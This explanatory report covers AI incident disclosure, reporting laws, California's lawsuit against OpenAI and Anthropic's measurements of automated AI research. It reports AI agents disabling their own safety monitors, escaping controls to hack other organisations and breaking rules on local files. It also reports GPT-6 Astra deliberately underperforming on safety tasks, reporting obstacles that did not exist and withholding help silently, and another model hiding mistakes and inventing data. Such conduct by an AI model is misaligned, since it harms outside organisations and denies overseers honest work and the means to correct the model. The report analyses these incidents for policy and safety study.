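Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no framework with "explicit disclosure standards". OpenAI hopes to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. For now, it writes and applies its own rules and decides whether it has complied with them.

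### What OpenAI has reported under it

OpenAI released six reports with the framework, all on older incidents. None broke the new targets, which did not yet exist. Under a deadline of 12 business days from discovery, the report on the earnings case would have been due on 10 June and the one on the stray instructions on 25 August. OpenAI published them 98 and 22 days after those dates, respectively.

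Among the other cases, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide mistakes and invented missing historical data while it was being trained. Other models used OpenAI's internal software repository to swap requests and answers between training sessions that were supposed to be separate. A group of agents were told to use only local files, but one of them uploaded a workbook to public hosting services so the others could fetch it. Many security experts told Axios that basic controls could have prevented many such incidents. Chen partly agreed, blaming both weak controls and models that had improved faster than OpenAI expected.

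Later reporting was quicker. In October, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened safety monitoring during internal work, within weeks of the events. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* quotes the company's admission that it had no "satisfying explanation".

Another report is a better test of whether to publish before knowing the cause. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, often did poor work on safety and alignment tasks. It added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. thezvi, who reproduces much of the report, writes that a project to evaluate sabotage by models was stuck for days until the researchers switched models.

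To test this, OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks, changing only how it described them, and graded the results against criteria Astra could not see. Astra met about 10% of the criteria when OpenAI described the task as safety research and about 16% when it described the task as work on improving capabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol scored essentially the same under both descriptions.

Both scores are low, which suggests the tasks were hard, but difficulty alone can't explain the gap because the tasks were matched. Most of the gap remained after the researchers removed explicit refusals and cases in which Astra's written reasoning showed a decision to hold back. The gap shrank substantially only when they removed every case in which the reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt.

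OpenAI also looked at its employees' ordinary use of Astra. The model's reasoning showed that it had decided to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. The real rates could be higher, since the experiment suggested that Astra often underperformed without writing down a decision to do so.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, called the finding "terrifying if true", because a model that secretly damages safety research could help produce unsafe successors. But Marcus Williams said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model treated the tasks as questionable and underperformed to avoid refusing openly. This is plausible, because some of the tasks involved attacking other models or training them to evade monitors.

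The results on ethical doubt support Williams' explanation, but they do not make the behaviour acceptable. The researcher Neel Nanda pointed out that a well-behaved model would tell the user it did not want to help. A safety team that receives bad work without a warning may conclude that its idea has failed.

OpenAI was right to publish without settling the argument, because anyone using Astra for safety research could immediately check its work more carefully or try another model without knowing Astra's motive. Keltan, who works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with extinction risk from AI, had already complained in September that Astra put subtle mistakes into work related to the institute but did well on his youth arts projects. One person's experience proves little, but the report gave him and others a controlled result to compare it with.

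The case also shows why a reporting system cannot rely on automated flags. OpenAI's misalignment monitors raised no alert in most of these sessions, and the company found the problem because several researchers complained. A rule that lets any employee flag a case is well suited to this kind of failure.

### What the law requires

Three sets of legal or quasi-legal rules overlap with OpenAI's voluntary rules. One is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI has signed it in full, and the code's safety chapter has applied since August 2025. The Next Web cites the code to qualify OpenAI's claim that no clear reporting standard existed.

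California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act creates a similar duty with a shorter deadline. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the incidents in the table.

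| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 5 days for a breach, 15 for the harms, from when the company becomes aware | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Nothing directly |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027; the reports are exempt from public-records requests |
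| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The office's annual reports |
| OpenAI's framework | Misalignment that OpenAI decides to disclose | 6 or 12 business days, or none | The public | OpenAI's report |

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition includes theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and loss of control over a model, if these lead to death or injury. It also includes actual harm from a "catastrophic risk". A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

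OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets these laws, shows that their threshold is high. The risks it covers include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI's response plan covers a much wider range of incidents. After investigating one, staff check whether the law requires a report and, if it does not, whether telling anyone outside the company is "advisable".

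Most of the incidents disclosed in 2026 fall well short of the legal triggers for reporting. Nobody was hurt when agents filled DSEwiki with posts, and The Next Web concludes that the episode fits none of the EU categories cleanly. The invented earnings figures, the uploaded workbook and the stray instructions also fall short. The Hugging Face breach probably counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code, but it fell far below SB 53's thresholds for injury or damage. Access to patients' records could count in Europe as serious harm to people's rights, depending on what the agents saw.

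The cases of deception are harder to classify. An agent that weakens monitoring, or secretly does bad work for a safety team, resembles the behaviour in SB 53's last category. But a company could reasonably argue that a single coding task did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. The developer therefore makes the first judgement about its own model, and nobody outside the company may know that the incident happened.

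The laws are also designed for regulators. If a report goes to an emergency office and stays confidential, the office can investigate and spot patterns across companies, and the developer has less reason to fear competitors or customers seeing the details. But other developers learn nothing from the report unless the office shares what it learned. Reports under OpenAI's framework reach everyone quickly but include only what OpenAI chooses to publish. A company could follow both approaches, and probably should for serious incidents.

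### California's lawsuit

California began a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September and subpoenaed OpenAI for information at the end of that month. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

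Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, one that endangers the community at large, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also accuses the company of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair and deceptive business practices. The alleged deception is that OpenAI told the public it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Both laws are much older than advanced AI, and their use here is consistent with the gap in SB 53, whose reporting duty would not cover most of these incidents.

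Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation, along with better monitoring and secure test environments. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents Bonta cites as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could instead count violations another way, such as by the number of customers misled. Court-ordered changes to monitoring and testing would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalty.

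The complaint draws heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures. It cites the October report on weakened monitoring and a November research report that found more capable models harder to supervise. Bonta's office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. This figure needs care because The Vanguard USA also quotes the office describing "at least 80 cyber incidents", and losing control of an agent is not necessarily a cyber incident.

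The state says it had little else to work with. In its complaint, quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), it says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also accuses the company of withholding the full list of incidents it knows about. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office says the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" and asks anyone with relevant information to come forward.

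OpenAI replied that the state appeared to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This is partly right, since Anthropic and Meta also had breaches, but their failures do not show that OpenAI's testing was safe. OpenAI also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with the attorney general. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether it answered the subpoenas properly.

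### Whether liability discourages candour

One concern is that the lawsuit could discourage companies from disclosing what they find. OpenAI chose to publish the October report, and within weeks the state was using it against the company. If a rival had found the same behaviour and kept quiet, a prosecutor would have had no report to quote. SolarWinds and Kevin Mandia of FireEye had both raised much the same concern.

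A company that faces no consequences for hiding an incident has little reason to reveal it. Bonta accuses OpenAI of careless testing, false assurances and inadequate answers to investigators. None of these accusations is about publishing too much. If they are true, dropping the case because OpenAI had been open about some incidents would let a company escape the consequences of its worst conduct by publishing a few reports.

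These arguments concern different parts of the same calculation. A company that cared only about its own losses would publish when:

cost of publishing < chance of being found out × cost of being found out

Suppose a company loses 10 units by publishing an incident and 50 by being caught hiding it. It then does better by hiding the incident if the chance of being caught is below 20%. If plaintiffs start using voluntary reports as evidence and the loss from publishing doubles, that threshold rises to 40%. If courts also double the penalty for concealment, it returns to 20%. These numbers are invented to illustrate that the effect of a lawsuit depends on which of the two losses it increases.

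Outsiders are also much more likely to discover some incidents than others. Anyone could have come across thousands of posts on a public wiki, and Hugging Face had detected its own breach and recorded the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI could not have kept either secret for long. But no outsider could have discovered that Astra withheld help in 0.25% of its employees' safety requests. Lawsuits that rely on voluntary reports are therefore most likely to suppress findings that only the company can make.

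Based on the allegations reported so far, California could have brought most of its case without OpenAI's disclosures. The state could have learned of the July breach from Hugging Face and compared it with OpenAI's public promises about safety. The use of the October report is more worrying because OpenAI published it quickly, before it understood the cause, and a good reporting rule should encourage companies to do that. A court could reduce the damage to that incentive by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for a lighter penalty, while still holding the company responsible for unsafe testing and anything it hid from investigators.

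OpenAI was still sharing information publicly in the week of the lawsuit, when it announced its agreements with four independent assessors. This is weak evidence about the effect of being sued, however, because according to ITPro, OpenAI had already promised independent assessments under an accord it signed at the White House.

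## Published data on automated AI research and the calls to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic began publishing figures on the danger that AI will take over the work of building better AI. Unlike the Hugging Face breach, this danger has no date or victim. Anthropic used the figures to argue that the world should be able to slow AI development down. By December it had concluded that it had met a warning threshold in its own safety policy. Several rivals had endorsed a slower pace, but the US government had rejected binding limits.

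### How Anthropic measured Claude's share of the work

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, on 4 June. It is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. Favaro and Clark wrote that AI had not reached that point and might never reach it, but could do so sooner than most institutions were ready for.

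Their best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This share of lines is probably a slight underestimate, because Anthropic cannot trace every line Claude wrote. It also doesn't show who did the thinking, since an engineer who decides what to build and lets Claude write all the code contributes no lines.

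Favaro and Clark also reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (Their introduction compares the present with 2021 to 2025 instead, a period that includes the start of the rise.) They conceded that this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. Staff were already struggling to review code as fast as Claude produced it. A rule from computing called Amdahl's law shows how much such bottlenecks matter:

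overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work not sped up + share sped up ÷ how much faster it goes)

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and Claude makes it eight times faster, the researcher's work as a whole becomes about 1.8 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8)). It would become only twice as fast even if coding were instant.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher speaking for himself, points out that a strict bottleneck would limit the amount of code too. If every project needed a fixed amount of non-coding work, and that work had taken half of people's time, code output could at most double. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that people are using much more code per project. Some of the extra code is probably worth less, since Anthropic says staff now build exploratory tools and do cleanup they would otherwise have skipped.

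Staff opinion was weaker evidence. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, but Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In May METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, partly for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

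Claude itself rated some of the other results. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. The figure for Opus 4.5, the best model five months earlier, was 51%. But in another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The 64% is reasonable evidence of progress between models, but it does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

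Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the result does not mean that real training now runs 52 times faster.

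Anthropic also had a team of Claude agents run a whole research project on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

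### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

In September Anthropic published an index of how automated its research had become. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Work counts as led by Claude when it reaches a level called AL4, at which people still supervise it.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings too. If the models tend to give Claude too much credit, the 26% is too high, and the trend is also unreliable if that tendency has changed since February. People could check for this by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

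Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it does not mean that research was going much faster. If the work Claude leads used to take 26% of people's time and now takes none, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35. Any larger gain must come from Claude helping with the other 74%. Anthropic's staff later told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people.

### Whether research was moving twice as fast

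Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI compresses two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be closely monitoring its internal AI development by then. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September it again reported no sustained doubling due to AI.

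The private version of the August report was less sure that the speed-up was below two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version's central estimate was just below two, and it described exceeding two overall as "plausible". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators. Someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" in the public version could easily imagine a speed-up of 1.3, so the public version was misleading even if it was strictly true.

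Some outsiders doubted that anything unusual was happening. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that OpenAI's models had shown flat results on real research tasks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress had continued at its old rate, apart from a jump at Mythos. But companies have stronger unreleased models, which Naam could not see.

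METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and saw test scores for three unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, whose results a computer can grade.

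METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices of method gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

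METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It gave little weight to informal polls on the company's Slack in which employees claimed to be up to 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's objections that people had answered with little effort and that helping individuals is not the same as speeding up a whole company.

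Anthropic's denial in September and METR's estimate in November are easier to reconcile than they look, because the threshold concerns the part of the speed-up that AI causes:

- Extra pace, on METR's central figure: 1.9 − 1 = 0.9
- AI's share of it: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- Pace with AI's contribution alone: 1.72 times the old rate

The same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4 at the two ends of the confidence interval. Research could therefore have roughly doubled in speed without AI having doubled it, and the data cannot show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

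*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic changed its position five days later, on 10 November, when it amended its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares, to say it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected of future models. In an assessment dated the day before, it had concluded that its newest released model had probably not met the threshold. Acting on a forecast makes sense here, because a company that waited until it had measured a sustained doubling would have less time to improve its security.

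### Which figures outsiders could check

| Claim | Who rated or measured it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of merged code | Anthropic, from its own records | Nothing directly |
| Engineers merged eight times as much code | Anthropic, from its own records | Nothing directly |
| Claude made training code 52 times faster | Anthropic, by timing it | Repeat it, if they had the starting code |
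| Claude led 26% of research | Claude models | Nothing directly |
| Models improved 1.9 times as fast | METR, using Anthropic's scores | The scores of released models |
| Mythos Preview could do tasks that take people at least 16 hours | METR | METR's methods and its results for other models |

METR's report was the best outside check, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. METR has less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate. It took no payment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models, and thezvi writes that its team had not expected to find much acceleration.

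Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In his full statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted material was commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason is serious, since the evidence most likely to persuade people that research is going too fast could also help a rival speed up. But withholding that evidence also protects Anthropic's lead, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each reason mattered.

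### The appeals to slow down

In the June post, Favaro and Clark wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing down or pausing, and that Anthropic expected to do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) described this as urging "an industrywide pause", which is much stronger. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that the company planned to raise the subject with lawmakers.

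Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, asking developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He proposed outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination between companies and cooperation between countries, and committed Anthropic to the evaluators even if no one else followed. Employees also called for a slower pace in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. People who see the internal data evidently took the danger seriously, but the letter does not let anyone else check that data.

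OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. OpenAI matched the promise on evaluators and signed its agreements with four of them in November. That pledge was fairly easy to make, because a company can work with evaluators without slowing down. Google released four leading models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

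Governments responded with voluntary measures and talks. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called simply an AI dialogue, according to Reuters. Another exchange is due by November. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

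The automation figures probably didn't lead to either measure. Both came in the months after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems, and a channel for reporting incidents is a natural response to a breach. The figures were supposed to justify limits on how fast a company may improve its models, and neither measure sets such a limit.

Amodei asked for such a limit in a second essay on 30 November. Anthropic had begun a new practice: when a new model advances the frontier, the company waits 14 days before using it for research on more capable successors, with an exemption for safety work. He wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had paused general releases of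 new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

The length of the wait matters. METR saw three unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic finished training them in July, in August to September, and in September to October, so they were roughly a month or two apart. A 14-day wait would still leave each model time to help with the next. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, Anthropic would often finish the next model before its predecessor could contribute, and people would do more of the work in between.

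### Whether the warnings were self-serving

Scientific American called the June warning "politically fraught" because Anthropic was asking to slow a race in which it was among the leaders. The company was also preparing to sell shares at a valuation of almost $1 trillion, so the warning could attract investors.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argued that regulation designed for companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and keep others out. He also said Amodei hadn't explained how to control the officials who would enforce the rules. The worry about officials is reasonable, but the wait Amodei proposed is an odd way to shut out competitors. If Congress copied Anthropic's internal rule, it would apply only to models that advance the frontier, so it would slow the leaders more than companies catching up.

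Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticizes the delay itself. No outsider saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and Anthropic decides when its security is good enough. Investors had read of a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus on 26 October, where it was listed as a business risk, and the public read about it in Amodei's essay 11 days after the shares began trading. The share price rose about 7% that morning, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay.

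But the prospectus also supports Anthropic's case. Companies can face legal action for misleading investors, as SolarWinds did over its statements about security, so a delay described in a prospectus is more believable than one announced in an essay. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did delay something.

Acting on its warnings has also put Anthropic at a disadvantage. Amodei said that the company had probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding Mythos back from February to June. Anthropic also gave METR access, and METR found that Anthropic's August report "overall understates" the acceleration, an awkward result a few weeks before a share sale. In September, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed an inquiry into AI companies, but Axios reported that the inquiry predated OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, so Amodei's essay cannot have prompted it.

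These costs make pure marketing an unlikely explanation, but they are small compared with the danger Anthropic describes. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi criticises the company for this, arguing that it is racing towards superintelligence to set an example of doing so responsibly, and that the example still falls far short of what safety requires. Anthropic's motives are probably mixed. That is a good reason to want evidence that others can check, but not to dismiss METR's estimate, which Anthropic did not make.

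### A danger with no victim to notify

Hugging Face could shut the agents out and replace its credentials within days, and Orion's users could switch the program off overnight. A faster rate of improvement has no comparable fix. If Anthropic's models are getting better twice as fast as before, no particular organisation has been harmed, and a regulator who reads the figure has no one to warn and no system to disconnect.

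The AI companies are best placed to act, but one that paused would lose customers, while everyone would share any gain in safety. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a 13-week (three-month) lead could delay twice, by six weeks each time, before a rival caught up. Favaro and Clark argued similarly in June that one company pausing alone would mostly change who was in front.

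A joint pause avoids this problem only if each company can tell that the others have stopped. Favaro and Clark note that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that countries took decades to build the inspections and trust behind nuclear treaties. The parties would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. OpenAI needed none of this to stop training after the Hugging Face breach, because it was dealing with its own models and a specific failure.

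When a danger is gradual, it is also easy to wait for better data. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 could support almost any policy, and another month of evidence would narrow it. But if progress is twice as fast as before, models will improve as much in the year a legislature takes to pass a law as they used to in two years.

Congress could reduce the uncertainty without publishing the "roadmap" that worries McCandlish. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. thezvi supports the idea and thinks members should read METR's full report of about 100 pages. A committee that had read it could tell the public whether the hidden evidence supports the claim that AI is causing most of the speed-up.

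## Thresholds and procedures for emergency disclosure

Weather forecasters often have to decide whether to warn a town about a storm that will probably miss it. They have a simple rule that compares the cost of preparing with the loss that preparing would prevent. An AI company can use the same rule to decide whether to publish a warning and how much detail to include, but it usually knows far less about how likely the harm is. Most proposals for AI emergencies therefore rely on fixed triggers and agreed procedures.

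### When a warning is worth its cost

Suppose that preparing for a storm costs C whether or not the storm arrives, and prevents a loss of L if it does. If the storm will hit with probability p, preparing pays off on average when p × L is greater than C. This gives the rule:

warn when p > C ÷ L

If C is 2 and L is 100, the threshold is 2%. At a probability of 3%, 97 of every 100 warnings will be false alarms, but together the 100 warnings will cost 200 units and save 300.

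Publishing a warning about an AI system can have two more costs. A false alarm may weaken people's response to the next warning, causing a loss K. Someone may also misuse the published details, causing an expected harm M. The company pays K only if the danger does not occur, which has probability 1 − p, but risks M either way. Publishing is therefore worthwhile when

p × L ≥ C + (1 − p) × K + M

which rearranges to

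p ≥ (C + K + M) ÷ (L + K)

Some invented numbers show how much these costs matter:

- C = 2 and L = 100, with no other costs: 2 ÷ 100 = 2%
- Adding K = 5: 7 ÷ 105 = 6.7%
- Adding M = 5 as well: 12 ÷ 105 = 11.4%

On these figures, a company that estimated an 8% chance of danger should not publish, but it might tell the organisations that run the affected software. Fewer people would respond or feel misled, so C and K might each fall to 1. The details would be less likely to reach an attacker, so M might fall to 0.5. Some people who needed the warning would miss it, so L might fall to 90. The threshold would then be 2.5 ÷ 91, or about 2.7%. At 8%, the company should therefore use staged disclosure, warning the operators now and waiting to tell the public.

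Giving everyone less detail can also lower the threshold, but only if people can still act on the warning. If leaving out technical details cuts M from 5 to 1 and L from 100 to 80, the threshold falls from 11.4% to 9.4%. If it instead cuts L to 50, because most readers can no longer tell whether they are affected, the threshold rises to 14.5%. Anthropic ran this risk in November 2025 when it published no indicators of compromise.

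The rule includes everyone's gains and losses, but a company might leave some out. Most of the loss L would fall on outsiders, while the company would face the lawsuits and lost sales that can follow a disclosure. The company will therefore tend to set its threshold too high, which is a good reason to set the threshold before an emergency and have someone outside the company help apply it.

A bigger difficulty is estimating p. Forecasters can count how often similar storms have hit, but nobody has a comparable record for AI models that escape their developers' control. If one careful analyst estimates 1% and another 20%, a threshold of 11.4% leads them to opposite decisions. Very large losses make this worse. If L were a million units, the threshold would be about 0.001%, and nobody can reliably tell a chance of 0.001% from one of 0.0001%. A company that applied the rule literally would announce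 every vague fear, and people would soon ignore its warnings.

A company that can't estimate p can still take steps that require so little effort that they are worthwhile even at the lowest credible estimate, such as asking possible victims to keep their logs. It can also agree in advance to act when a particular event happens, so staff only have to recognise the event.

### What false alarms do to later warnings

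In the example, K raised the threshold from 2% to 6.7%, so it matters how much false alarms weaken later warnings. The best evidence comes from American tornado warnings, because about three-quarters of them are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that similar tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. Longer advance warning had a benefit of about the same size, so it was unclear whether forecasters could save lives by issuing more warnings, with more false alarms, or by issuing fewer.

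Other studies have found little or no effect. Dow and Cutter (*Crying Wolf*, 1998) surveyed South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in 1996 that came ashore in North Carolina instead. The first false alarm had little influence on whether people evacuated before the second hurricane. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (*Cry Wolf Effect?*, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether its residents said they took shelter.

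The difference may come partly from what the researchers measured. People can misremember or exaggerate how they responded to a warning, whereas deaths are much harder to misreport. But places with many false alarms may differ in ways that Simmons and Sutter's statistics did not capture, such as how easily residents can reach a shelter. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to report taking protective action, even though their beliefs about the false-alarm rate did not match the real one. They may have responded less without deciding that the warnings were unreliable, which could link the two sets of results.

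On balance, K is probably above zero, but none of these studies can show its value for an AI company. Tornado warnings are frequent and come from a public agency with a long record. An AI company might issue one emergency warning a year, and many readers already suspect it of advertising. Its first false alarm could therefore reduce trust in it more than a forecaster's hundredth would reduce trust in the forecaster.

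### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, agreed in advance to issue a notice when an asteroid more than about 10 metres across had over a 1% chance of hitting Earth.

On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile found asteroid 2024 YR4, which early estimates put at 40 to 90 metres across. A month later, its estimated chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1%, and the International Asteroid Warning Network issued a notice on 29 January. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025, the highest on record for an object of that size or larger. By 24 February it had fallen to 0.004%.

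The chance of an impact rose to 3.1% because better observations had narrowed the asteroid's possible positions, not because it had moved closer to a collision course. Suppose the first observations leave a line of equally likely positions 100 Earth diameters long, with Earth somewhere on it, so the chance of an impact is about 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 33 Earth diameters and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. In most cases, further observations will shorten the line until Earth is no longer on it, and the chance will drop to almost nothing.

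NASA and the European Space Agency published the changing figures as they came in. The European agency explained early on that the probability often rises before it falls, so the later sharp drop did not look like a mistake. Some newspapers still called the asteroid a "city killer". The episode is a weak test of whether such warnings cause panic, because nobody had a reason to flee from an impact nearly eight years away.

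A threshold as low as 1% made sense because responding took little effort. The notice mainly led to more observations, and nobody had to evacuate a city or launch a spacecraft. The astronomers had also settled whether a 1% chance justified alarming people before they knew of this asteroid, so they didn't have to argue about it in January.

An AI company could copy that part, but two other advantages would be harder to reproduce. Observatories around the world could recalculate the odds from shared measurements, whereas an AI company holds most of the evidence itself. An announcement also can't alter an asteroid's path, but it can lead a hacker to change plans.

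### What should trigger a warning about AI

Some AI policies already set triggers in advance, usually based on what a model can do. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends that China require developers to adopt such policies. It describes a framework published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI, in which "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for more protection and oversight, and crossing a "red line" can stop further development or release. The European code of practice also asks companies to estimate when their models might pass the highest risk level they have defined, so that authorities can plan.

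Developers can test a model's capabilities more easily than they can estimate the probability of a disaster. But a capability test can't detect that a model has already broken into another company's servers, so an emergency procedure also needs triggers based on incidents.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. The criteria ask, for instance, whether AI helped to cause the incident, how severe the harm was, whether it could spread across borders and whether anyone can reverse it. There are three possible outcomes:

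- **Escalate:** countries need to coordinate their response.
- **Alert:** countries should share information or offer help.
- **Discard:** no international response is needed.

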